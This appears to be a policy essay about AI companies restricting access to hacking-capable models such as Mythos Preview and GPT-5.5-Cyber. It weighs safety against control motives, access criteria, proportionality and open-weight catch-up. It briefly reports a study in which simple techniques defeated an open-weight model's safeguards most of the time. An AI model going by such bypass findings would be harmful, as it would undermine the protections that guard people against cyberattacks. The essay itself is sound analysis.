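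Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar accusation about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters to chosen customers. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but thought fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. Altman runs a competing company, so his opinion of Anthropic's motives is weak evidence on its own.

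On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), although investors might have been expected to dislike the delay. The shares closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

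Investors had a reason to buy Anthropic's shares other than the delay, so the rise in price doesn't show that they reward caution or that the delay cost the company nothing. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating common forms of encryption, and Reuters reported that Monday that the company was planning an announcement on a related subject. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly*, thought this was the most important of "numerous factors". The shares had also risen on the Friday before, when nobody outside the company had reason to expect the delay. They had been recovering after falling from their initial price of $83 into the $70s.

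With so much happening at once, nobody can tell how investors judged the delay. It may have raised the price, or lowered it by less than the rumours raised it. A researcher could compare trades just before and just after each piece of news, but much of the news came out while the market was closed.

The rise weakens the claim that Anthropic must be sincere because the market punishes caution. It doesn't show that the company is cynical, since investors can reward a sincere decision. Amodei also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models, mostly to work on safety and security. That is harder to fake than an essay, because those people can't build products while they do that work. But some of the work is meant to make the models harder to steal, which a company trying to keep its lead would also want.

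### When competitors end up doing the same thing

In late April, OpenAI criticised Anthropic's approach of restricting powerful security models to a limited group of approved partners, as Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reported. About a week later, OpenAI adopted parts of that approach by releasing GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure.

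The reversal was smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. At the ordinary level, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack for a published flaw. Vetted defenders get a version that writes the attack so that they can test their repairs. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try the attack on a live system. OpenAI said the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests. It therefore restricted who could use its model with fewer safeguards, while Anthropic had restricted a whole model. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users in April, before it criticised the limits on partners.

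Still, the two companies' access policies became more alike. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026), OpenAI offered its model to vetted European defenders and EU institutions in June, and within days Anthropic opened Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

One explanation is that both companies faced the same danger. When OpenAI released its preview, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts in British tests, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep presenting itself as the open alternative, so its decision to restrict access suggests that its staff thought the danger was real.

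The other explanation is that OpenAI saw its competitor benefit from exclusivity and copied it. Dozens of organisations had been asking Anthropic for access, the press had covered little else in AI security for weeks, and Anthropic was talking to officials about national defence. Altman called the exclusivity "incredible marketing", so OpenAI had noticed that it worked.

Both companies were also talking to the U.S. government. OpenAI wrote that conversations with national security leaders had informed its approach, and the White House was then considering executive actions on new models. If officials urged both companies to be careful, the companies' agreement would reflect the officials' opinion rather than two independent judgments.

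The convergence is therefore better evidence that the models are dangerous than of the companies' motives. It reduces the likelihood that Anthropic invented the threat, so Mythos Preview belongs with the dangerous models in the example, where a restriction changes the odds very little. It doesn't show whether either company also enjoyed having something to withhold. The most helpful comparison would be with models that nobody considers dangerous. If OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted a model with no hacking or biological abilities, and each cited the other's restriction as a precedent, imitation would be the better explanation.

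### Inferring motive from fit

American constitutional lawyers have a method for judging motives they can't observe. When a government treats people differently because of their race, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that requiring a close fit helps expose hidden motives, because officials who really wanted to achieve the stated purpose would have chosen a rule that matched it. If the rule fits the stated purpose badly and another purpose well, the other purpose was probably the real reason.

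An older case, decided before the modern test, shows how this works. In the 1880s, San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's supervisors. The rule had a plausible safety reason, since fire was a serious danger in a wooden city. But the supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and allowed about 80 non-Chinese applicants to run laundries in similar conditions. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court found that hostility to the applicants' race and nationality was the only explanation. The Court could infer this without evidence from private letters, because an owner's race had no effect on the fire risk.

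The method allows for confounding because it takes the danger as given and examines how the rule responds to it. A restriction can fit badly by excluding people who pose little danger or by admitting people who pose as much danger as those it excludes. The San Francisco supervisors did the second. Admitting dangerous users is stronger evidence of a motive other than safety, since someone who restricts access out of fear tends to exclude too many people rather than too few.

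Poor fit can also have innocent causes. Anthropic's shutdown in June fitted the Commerce Department's order very badly, but only because the company couldn't check nationality quickly. Gatekeepers in a hurry also make crude rules, and those facing a new danger may not know which users are harmless. A gatekeeper's behavior after someone points out the mistake is more informative, because by then the gatekeeper can no longer blame haste.

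Ely's method is also limited when applied to AI, because someone seeking control can choose a stated purpose broad enough to fit almost any rule. A reader can compare "preventing hackers from using the model" with a list of who was refused access, but "keeping AI safe" is too broad for that comparison to show much.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

If critics treated every restriction on a dangerous model as an attempt at control, they would accuse the example's 720 safety-motivated gatekeepers in order to catch its 190 control-seekers. Some of the 720 would learn to avoid restrictions, and if a quarter of them did so with their next dangerous model, 180 more such models would be available to everyone. The control-seekers would probably keep restricting access, since for them the advantage outweighs some bad publicity. They would then make up 190 of the 730 gatekeepers still restricting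 access, or 26%, so the accusations would have made the remaining restrictions look more suspicious by driving out sincere gatekeepers.

Missing a real attempt at exclusive control can be worse than wrongly suspecting one. Other companies may copy the attempt, and exclusive access can lead to a lasting advantage or, in the extreme case Forethought describes, a coup.

How sure an observer needs to be depends on the response. Let p be the chance that the gatekeeper seeks control, B the benefit of responding if it does, and L the loss from responding if it doesn't. Responding is worthwhile if p × B exceeds (1 − p) × L, which means p must exceed L ÷ (B + L).

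In another invented example, forcing a developer to release a dangerous model might do $900 million of damage if the restriction was justified and $300 million of good if it wasn't. An observer would then need to be 75% sure that the restriction was unjustified before forcing a release. Asking for confidential records might cost $5 million if the restriction was justified and bring $45 million of benefit if it wasn't, so the observer would need to be only 10% sure. The 21% chance for the dangerous model would therefore justify asking for the records but not forcing a release. By these thresholds, the same is true of the 60% chance for the low-risk model, but forcing its release would do far less damage, so the observer could demand it with much less certainty.

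The two mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. A developer that had to hand over records without good reason has lost some staff time, but nobody can take back model weights that an official wrongly forced it to publish.

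## Published criteria for who gets access

John Hart Ely's method compares a rule with the purpose its makers gave for it, so it works only if there is a rule. If a gatekeeper decides each case privately, outsiders can examine only the list of people who got access, and they may not be able to find one.

Publishing rules is easy, and a gatekeeper that wants control can publish vague ones. A rule is good evidence of a safety motive only if it could require the gatekeeper to admit someone it would rather keep out. One way to judge this is to ask whether a stranger who had read the rule and the applicant's file could predict the decision. The stranger could do so if the rule admits any adult with a passport and a security key, but not if it admits "trusted partners".

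The table compares Project Glasswing at its launch with three regimes as they stood in autumn 2026. Daybreak is OpenAI's current name for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

| | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Nobody; Anthropic invited partners | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations, and individuals for the lower tier | Developers can submit models; would-be users have no published route |
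| What they must show | No published test | Identity, security work and account security, plus proof of expertise for Red Team Access | Identity, intended use and account security, plus broader factors | Unknown |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI; the White House reportedly approves partner lists | Various officials, with the developer |
| How fast | No published target | Two days, two weeks or no target, depending on the tier | No published target | No published date for partners |
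| After a refusal | No published procedure | Reapply after seven days | Try again if the system offers it | No published procedure |
| Discretion left | Complete | Wide, especially in the top tier | Wide, especially in the top tier | Almost complete, as far as outsiders can tell |

### Anthropic moves from invitations to applications

In April, Anthropic described its Glasswing partners as organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many organisations outside the project could have described themselves the same way, so the description doesn't work as a test for who gets access, and an organisation that Anthropic passed over had no rule to cite.

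We can infer very little about Anthropic's motives in April from the lack of any rules. A company that had just found thousands of flaws and wanted them fixed would call the firms it knew, and so would a company choosing favourites. The absence of rules would have been harder to excuse after six months.

By then Anthropic had written some. It already ran a Cyber Verification Program, through which security workers could apply for looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it added Mythos and divided the programme into tiers, with rules that it sets out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

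- *Defense Access* is for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software. They prove their identity, describe their work and attest to measures such as multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- *Red Team Access* is for authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, though Anthropic warns that high demand has slowed its reviews.
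- *Specialized Access* is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target time.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence each type of applicant needs. A security firm can qualify with any one of several items, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has none of these must provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

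An outsider could predict many refusals from these lists, but approvals are harder to predict because Anthropic warns that matching a description doesn't guarantee approval. An applicant that asks for too much access gets any lower tier it qualifies for while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, though Anthropic doesn't promise to explain the refusal.

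An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify, including the risk that somebody could divert its access or compel it to share. Anthropic also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The later version omits this list, so a firm that works mostly for the police would not learn from it that its customers may count against its application.

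The later version does limit Anthropic's discretion slightly. The earlier one let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access and set no condition for doing so. The later one lets it do so in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic still judges whether a violation occurred, but it has named the ground for acting. Outsiders can notice such changes only because the rules are public.

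### OpenAI's "clear, objective criteria"

In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access. It planned to automate more of the process over time. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and advanced research.

The rules for individuals come close to meeting the promise. OpenAI says a person applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. Someone with no connection to OpenAI could follow these steps, but OpenAI says completing them doesn't guarantee approval.

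Other parts of the decision are much less objective. OpenAI also weighs risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A security firm with a million customers will probably do better on that last factor than a town's water company, and two reviewers could easily disagree about how much it should count. Red is open only to organisations. Anthropic publishes a list of qualifying evidence for Red Team Access, but OpenAI publishes none for Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

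The tier makes a large difference for advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Stack, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95% of these requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% for Blue members and 1.5% for everyone else. OpenAI's rules are clearest for Blue access, which adds almost nothing for this kind of work, and vaguest for Red access. Anthropic's rules also become less predictable towards the top tier. This could be sensible, since a mistake there would do more harm and there are fewer applicants to review, but it also gives both companies the most freedom to play favourites when granting their most valuable access.

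Blue membership has also become less useful with newer models. Members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but with GPT-6.2 Astra they have the same safeguards as the public unless their organisation has Red approval. A gatekeeper can narrow access this way without changing its eligibility rules, so outsiders need to track what each tier includes as well as who can join it.

A refused applicant has little recourse. OpenAI tells individuals that Support can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved instantly complained that the application to OpenAI kept failing after the identity check had succeeded, and suspected a bug. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that verification did not support "retries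 or appeals", though OpenAI's current rules allow another attempt when the system offers one. One complaint can't show how common such failures are, but OpenAI has since admitted that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access and ask them to reapply.

OpenAI also has wider discretion over existing members than Anthropic does, at least on paper. Its terms for companies let it suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". That last phrase could cover commercial reasons.

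### The rules for biology

OpenAI also vets organisations that want its models to refuse fewer biology requests. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, a channel for reporting misconduct, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These conditions fit the stated danger well, since a laboratory needs to know who is using the model to stop an employee from abusing it. Applicants don't need an existing OpenAI account.

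OpenAI's rules for access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology models, include a commercial condition. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply, though laboratories at American universities have a separate route. OpenAI says another life-science programme is for "select institutions" that have service agreements, and it weighs their biosafety and security controls.

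Anthropic was more restrictive. In August, it said that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use its Opus models. It was also setting up an access programme with the US government. Blocking by subject is predictable and treats every customer alike, but it excludes vaccine laboratories as well as terrorists.

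### The federal framework and the White House list

Executive Order 14409 was partly a response to Mythos, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The order uses a classified test to decide which models it covers, and it does not define the trusted partners who may use them early. A hospital that wants early access therefore has no published standard to meet or application process to follow.

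The framework that agencies wrote under the order might fill these gaps, but the administration has kept it secret. According to SmarterX, officials explained it in August to roughly a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios reported that only companies in the process receive the details, so other companies, researchers and allied governments have to guess. It was unclear whether a foreign government could even be a trusted partner. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding information about it.

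According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), various officials will carry out the review rather than a single office. That might make it harder for one person to reward friends, but it also makes it harder for an excluded organisation to find out who is responsible.

The administration's role in choosing partners is even less clear. It approved the partners that received GPT-5.6 in June, according to PYMNTS, and by July the lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed its approval too. Yet The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that a White House official told CNBC the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

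Both accounts could be literally true, since approving a list of customers isn't the same as approving a release. But a security firm missing from a list can't tell whether the developer left it off or an official removed it, and it can't ask for the criteria behind a decision the government denies making. Nobody has publicly explained whether list approval would apply to Daybreak Blue, which is open to individuals, or how it would work there.

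Security officials tend to classify things whatever their motives, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of patronage. Keeping the definition of a trusted partner secret is more suspicious, because a head start for defenders helps only if they get the model. A government that wanted hospitals and electricity companies to have it would want them to know how to qualify.

### What can reasonably stay secret

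Gatekeepers need one set of criteria for deciding which models are dangerous enough to restrict and another for deciding who may have access to them anyway. The case for keeping the first set secret is stronger.

A developer that knew the tasks in the National Security Agency's classified test could train a model to fail them and escape review. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the government worries about in its own systems. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but the government could still publicly describe the level of ability that brings a model under the framework. OpenAI does this with the "high" and "critical" levels in its Preparedness Framework.

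The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that OpenAI's framework covers a model's capability but not who may use it. OpenAI had delayed Astra over its hacking ability and, three days later, released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. The decisions are easier to reconcile once we consider users as well as the model's danger, because OpenAI released the second model only to organisations it had vetted. Anthropic has been clearer about users than about models. It now publishes detailed evidence lists, but in the spring it never defined the safeguards it considered strong enough for a general release.

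The main argument for keeping user criteria secret is that people can evade exact thresholds more easily if they know them. If a company accepted any firm that had existed for a year, a criminal group could buy a dormant one. Anthropic publishes that condition, but it also asks for certified testers and proof of recent work. Faking all of these is expensive, while an honest firm already has most of them, so the requirements, like the schooling in Spence's model, can be public and still keep most impostors out.

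Methods for detecting forged documents stop working once forgers know them, so OpenAI is right not to explain its identity checks in detail. It could still tell a refused applicant whether the problem was the document, the account or the intended use. This would help some impostors correct their mistakes, but Anthropic accepts a similar risk by letting people it has refused try again after a week.

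### How public rules can favour insiders

A rule can be public, precise and the same for everyone, but still much easier for some applicants to meet. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must prove that the company has a serious security programme. The cybersecurity section of its annual report is enough, and large listed companies have usually published that already. A private company may have to pay for an independent security certificate or an audit report, or show that it has spent at least a year paying outsiders to report flaws. An expert who works alone can't get Red Team Access.

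The safety reason for this requirement is plausible, because a company that can't protect its own accounts may let a powerful hacking tool leak. Anthropic also gives security firms an alternative that is easier to meet, since even a new firm may have earned credit for finding a flaw. That suggests Anthropic was trying to measure competence as well as size.

The treatment of Glasswing's members is harder to justify. In the earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic moved them to Specialized Access and exempted them from reapproval for current models. A new applicant for that tier has to show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids, and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members, which included software makers and a bank, before it published any criteria. They had a record of using Mythos Preview, and cutting them off in the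 middle of repairs would have been foolish. But Anthropic could have let them keep their access while it checked them against the new rules.

Paid agreements can also favour insiders. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee Daybreak access, but most GPT-Rosalind applicants need an agreement before they can request access. A Business agreement is a low barrier for a company, but it may exclude a public laboratory abroad that can't sign one. It isn't obvious that requiring an agreement adds any safety beyond verified identity and good controls.

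Rules about resale affect organisations that have no security team and rely on a supplier. A small electricity company's protection, for example, may depend on whether its supplier qualifies for access. In June OpenAI opened a partner programme that let vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals in the products and services they provide to customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a member sells, and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

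OpenAI has made some effort to reach defenders with little money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support over six months, starting in the United States. The Next Web noted that this also puts OpenAI's models inside water treatment plants and regional banks, where they may be hard to replace. Under a separate agreement running until the end of 2028, OpenAI promised Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified government body in the United States, including state, local and tribal ones. Outsiders can easily predict who qualifies under that rule, but it favours customers that OpenAI has other reasons to please.

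### The figures that would settle it

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits in its published rules to reporting how many applicants it refuses. A useful report would give the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals for each tier, with the reasons and waiting times. It would also show which applicants were already large customers.

Overall approval rates could wrongly suggest favouritism. Suppose a developer receives 200 applications from existing customers, 160 of them with strong evidence, and 200 from newcomers, 60 of them with strong evidence. It applies the same standard to both groups, approving 90% of applications with strong evidence and 30% of the others. It then approves 156 customers (78%) and 96 newcomers (48%). Favouritism would show up as a difference in approval rates between customers and newcomers with the same evidence. If the developer approved 90% of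 customers with strong evidence but only 60% of such newcomers, it would have to explain why.

Even if a developer treated applicants with the same evidence equally, it might still be asking for the wrong evidence. To check, it would have to compare how often approved members misused their access. If members with expensive certificates misused it as often as members who had shown only proof of identity and recent work, requiring certificates would keep people out without making anyone safer. A developer that cared about safety would then drop the requirement.

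A list of the federal regime's trusted partners and the organisations that officials rejected would be enough to begin with. Some names might have to stay secret, such as a company whose inclusion would reveal a weakness in a military system. That can't be true of every hospital and bank, and officials could publish the number of partners in each industry without naming any.

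## Whether the restriction matches the risk

A rule can be public, precise and evenly applied and still shut out far more people than the danger requires. Lawyers call the fit between a measure and the danger it addresses proportionality. Anyone checking an access restriction for it can work in three steps:

1. *Measure the danger.* Work out who could do what harm with the model, and how much of that harm the restriction would prevent.
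2. *Find the least restrictive measure that is enough.* Rank the options from mild to severe (monitoring, filters, identity checks, vetted tiers, withholding the model) and stop at the mildest one that meets the danger.
3. *Apply the same standard to like risks.* A gatekeeper that restricts one model should restrict others that are equally dangerous, or explain the difference. Australia's salmon ban failed partly on this point.

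Anthropic moved to a milder measure in June, when it released Fable 5 to everyone with filters. Its researchers later produced some evidence that filters can be enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to attack the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, but never on Claude models with safeguards. However, Anthropic was testing its own filters, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques.

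### The harm a model adds

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. It became central to AI policy in 2024, during a debate about open-weight models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should describe existing risks and defences before assessing the risk an open model adds, and found that most studies of misuse had not done so. That year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Both judgments concerned much weaker models. AISI, quoted by CMS, said that two years before Mythos Preview, the best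 models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

Suppose criminals with free tools would break into 100 hospitals a year, and into 130 if a restricted model were on general sale. The marginal risk of selling the model is the 30 additional break-ins. Then someone publishes an open-weight model that raises the number of break-ins with free tools to 125. The restriction now prevents only five break-ins a year, though it still denies the model to as many hospitals. If those hospitals could have used the model to prevent ten break-ins a year, the restriction does more harm than good.

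Judging each release by its marginal risk misses how small increases add up. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises total harm by 5%, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have raised it by 63%. Toh and Jain avoid this by basing access on the system's own capability, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and the field it works in. Under their scheme, a very capable model would stay in the most restricted tier even after an equally capable one became free to download. This would prevent the gradual buildup of harm but keep some restrictions that protect nobody.

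### Attempts to reproduce Mythos's findings

If outsiders can already do what a restricted model does, its marginal risk is close to zero. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published within two days of Anthropic's April announcement, tested whether they can. Fort founded AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so he gains if customers decide they don't need Mythos.

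Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the piece of code containing each one, and gave it to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no way to run code.

| Fort's test | Result |
|---|---|
| A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system | All 8 models found it |
| The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | 1 of 8 models worked out the whole problem, and another worked out part of it |
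| The same FreeBSD code after repair (6 models, 3 tries each) | 12 of 18 answers reported a flaw that wasn't there |

The smallest model that found the FreeBSD flaw cost $0.11 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that developers charge for. Fort concluded that much of the ability to find flaws was already widely available, and that the advantage lay in the system built around a model.

Critics replied that Fort had pointed the models at the flawed code, sometimes with a hint about what kind of error to look for. In the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack. The models' false alarms support this criticism. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain flaws. A model that caught all ten but flagged sound code as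 often as Fort's models flagged the repaired code would raise about 6,670 alarms, about 6,660 of them false. In Anthropic's open-source scan, by contrast, nine in ten of the suspected flaws that people checked were real.

Fort accepted much of this. He called his results an upper bound on how well these models would do if they had to search a whole program alone, but argued that a well-built system, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before the model sees the code. AISLE's record on real software supports his argument better than the test does. Since mid-2025 its system, which uses models from several developers, has found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and more than 180 across over 30 projects. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had also found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a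 tool for transferring data. In the same code, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A second firm, Vidoc Security, tested two models already on sale, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a freely available coding agent. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found a separate flaw in certificate checking on every attempt. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to anyone, so if the danger was that a model could find such flaws, Anthropic was treating similar risks differently.

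Its researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and join these into a complete one, rather than by its ability to find flaws. Neither replication tested that whole process. Fort did ask his models to plan an attack on FreeBSD, and their plans were sensible, but none included Mythos Preview's method of delivering an attack too large for the space available. He acknowledged that Mythos stood apart in this kind of invention.

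Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models build attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It also explained that GPT-5.5 had seemed to catch up so quickly because some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Those comparisons therefore understated the lead.

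Epoch AI was less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

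The April restriction therefore fitted the danger of people building attacks much better than the danger of people finding flaws. Few people could get help of this quality with building attacks, but many could already get help with finding flaws. Ideally, Anthropic would have sold the model's help with finding flaws and restricted its help with building attacks. That is difficult, because the best way to prove that a flaw is real is often to build the attack, and Anthropic said in the spring that its filters weren't ready. The Decoder also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity. If so, part of the mismatch came from limited capacity rather than from safety concerns or a wish for control.

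### When the reason for a restriction expires

Even a restriction that fits the danger at first loses its purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability is shorter, about four months according to a May estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

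The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a somewhat smaller gap in hacking ability with two older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Counting forward from the day each restriction began gives the dates on which an attacker whom Anthropic had turned away could expect to download a substitute:

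| Model | Restricted from | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 9 January 2027 |

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview's hacking ability stopped justifying keeping it from the public between 7 October and 7 November. Anthropic's own researchers put the date slightly earlier. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports 50 working attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A week after the researchers' post, Anthropic opened Mythos to applications, as a company restricting access for safety would, though it kept the vetting.

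The estimate is less exact than it looks in the table. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the best open model as level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, or between 23 March and 23 April. Mythos Preview, a large jump, appeared in the middle of that period, so an open model could match the closed models of March and still be well behind those of mid-April. AISI warned that its own figure couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

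The case for restriction starts over with a newer model because it can do things that the freely available ones can't. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a web browser's code. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, so Fable 5's advantage was in building attacks. Anthropic could therefore defend restricting Mythos 5 in October even if its reason for restricting Mythos Preview no longer applied.

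When a developer introduces a stronger model, the new restriction period covers only that model's extra ability. If a developer introduces a stronger model every two months and restricts each one for six, it will always have three under restriction, and excluded users will never have the current one, even though each restriction might be justified by itself. Those users are still better off if the developer opens each older model when its restriction period ends. A developer seeking control would be more likely to use the new model as a reason to keep the old one closed.

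Governments may also treat similar risks differently when models are open-weight. The White House framework leaves these models out, yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received. A rule based only on danger would cover such a model. But officials can't recall a file that people have already downloaded, so the omission may reflect the limits of their power more than their motives.

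### Foreign availability

American export law has a formal version of this test. Under rules that grew out of the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department can find that a product controlled for national security reasons has "foreign availability", meaning that the restricted country can get a product of comparable quality from outside the United States in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

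An exporter can submit evidence of foreign availability, which the Commerce Department must assess. If the department agrees, it lifts the control unless the president decides that doing so would harm national security. In that case, the president must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. If the negotiations haven't succeeded within six months, which the president can extend to 18, the control ends. In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher used a finding of foreign availability to let American companies sell a common class of desktop computer to the Soviet bloc, despite objections from the Defense Department.

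GLM-5.3 would easily meet most of these conditions. It comes from China, anyone can download it, and copying it costs almost nothing, so quantity is no obstacle. The dispute would be over quality. On the evidence above, an exporter would have a good case that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview and a weaker case that it is comparable to Mythos 5. Negotiation would be pointless, because Z.ai couldn't withdraw the copies even if Beijing ordered it to.

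The export rules don't fit AI perfectly. They don't count American substitutes, so the availability of GPT-5.5 wouldn't be a reason against a control on Mythos Preview, even though a criminal could use either. They also cover what a foreign state can obtain, while much of the worry about hacking models is about gangs. Their main advantage is that an excluded seller can force officials to examine the evidence and respond to it.

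### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The availability test is much harder to apply when the restricted thing is a discovery. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The NSA also wanted them to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

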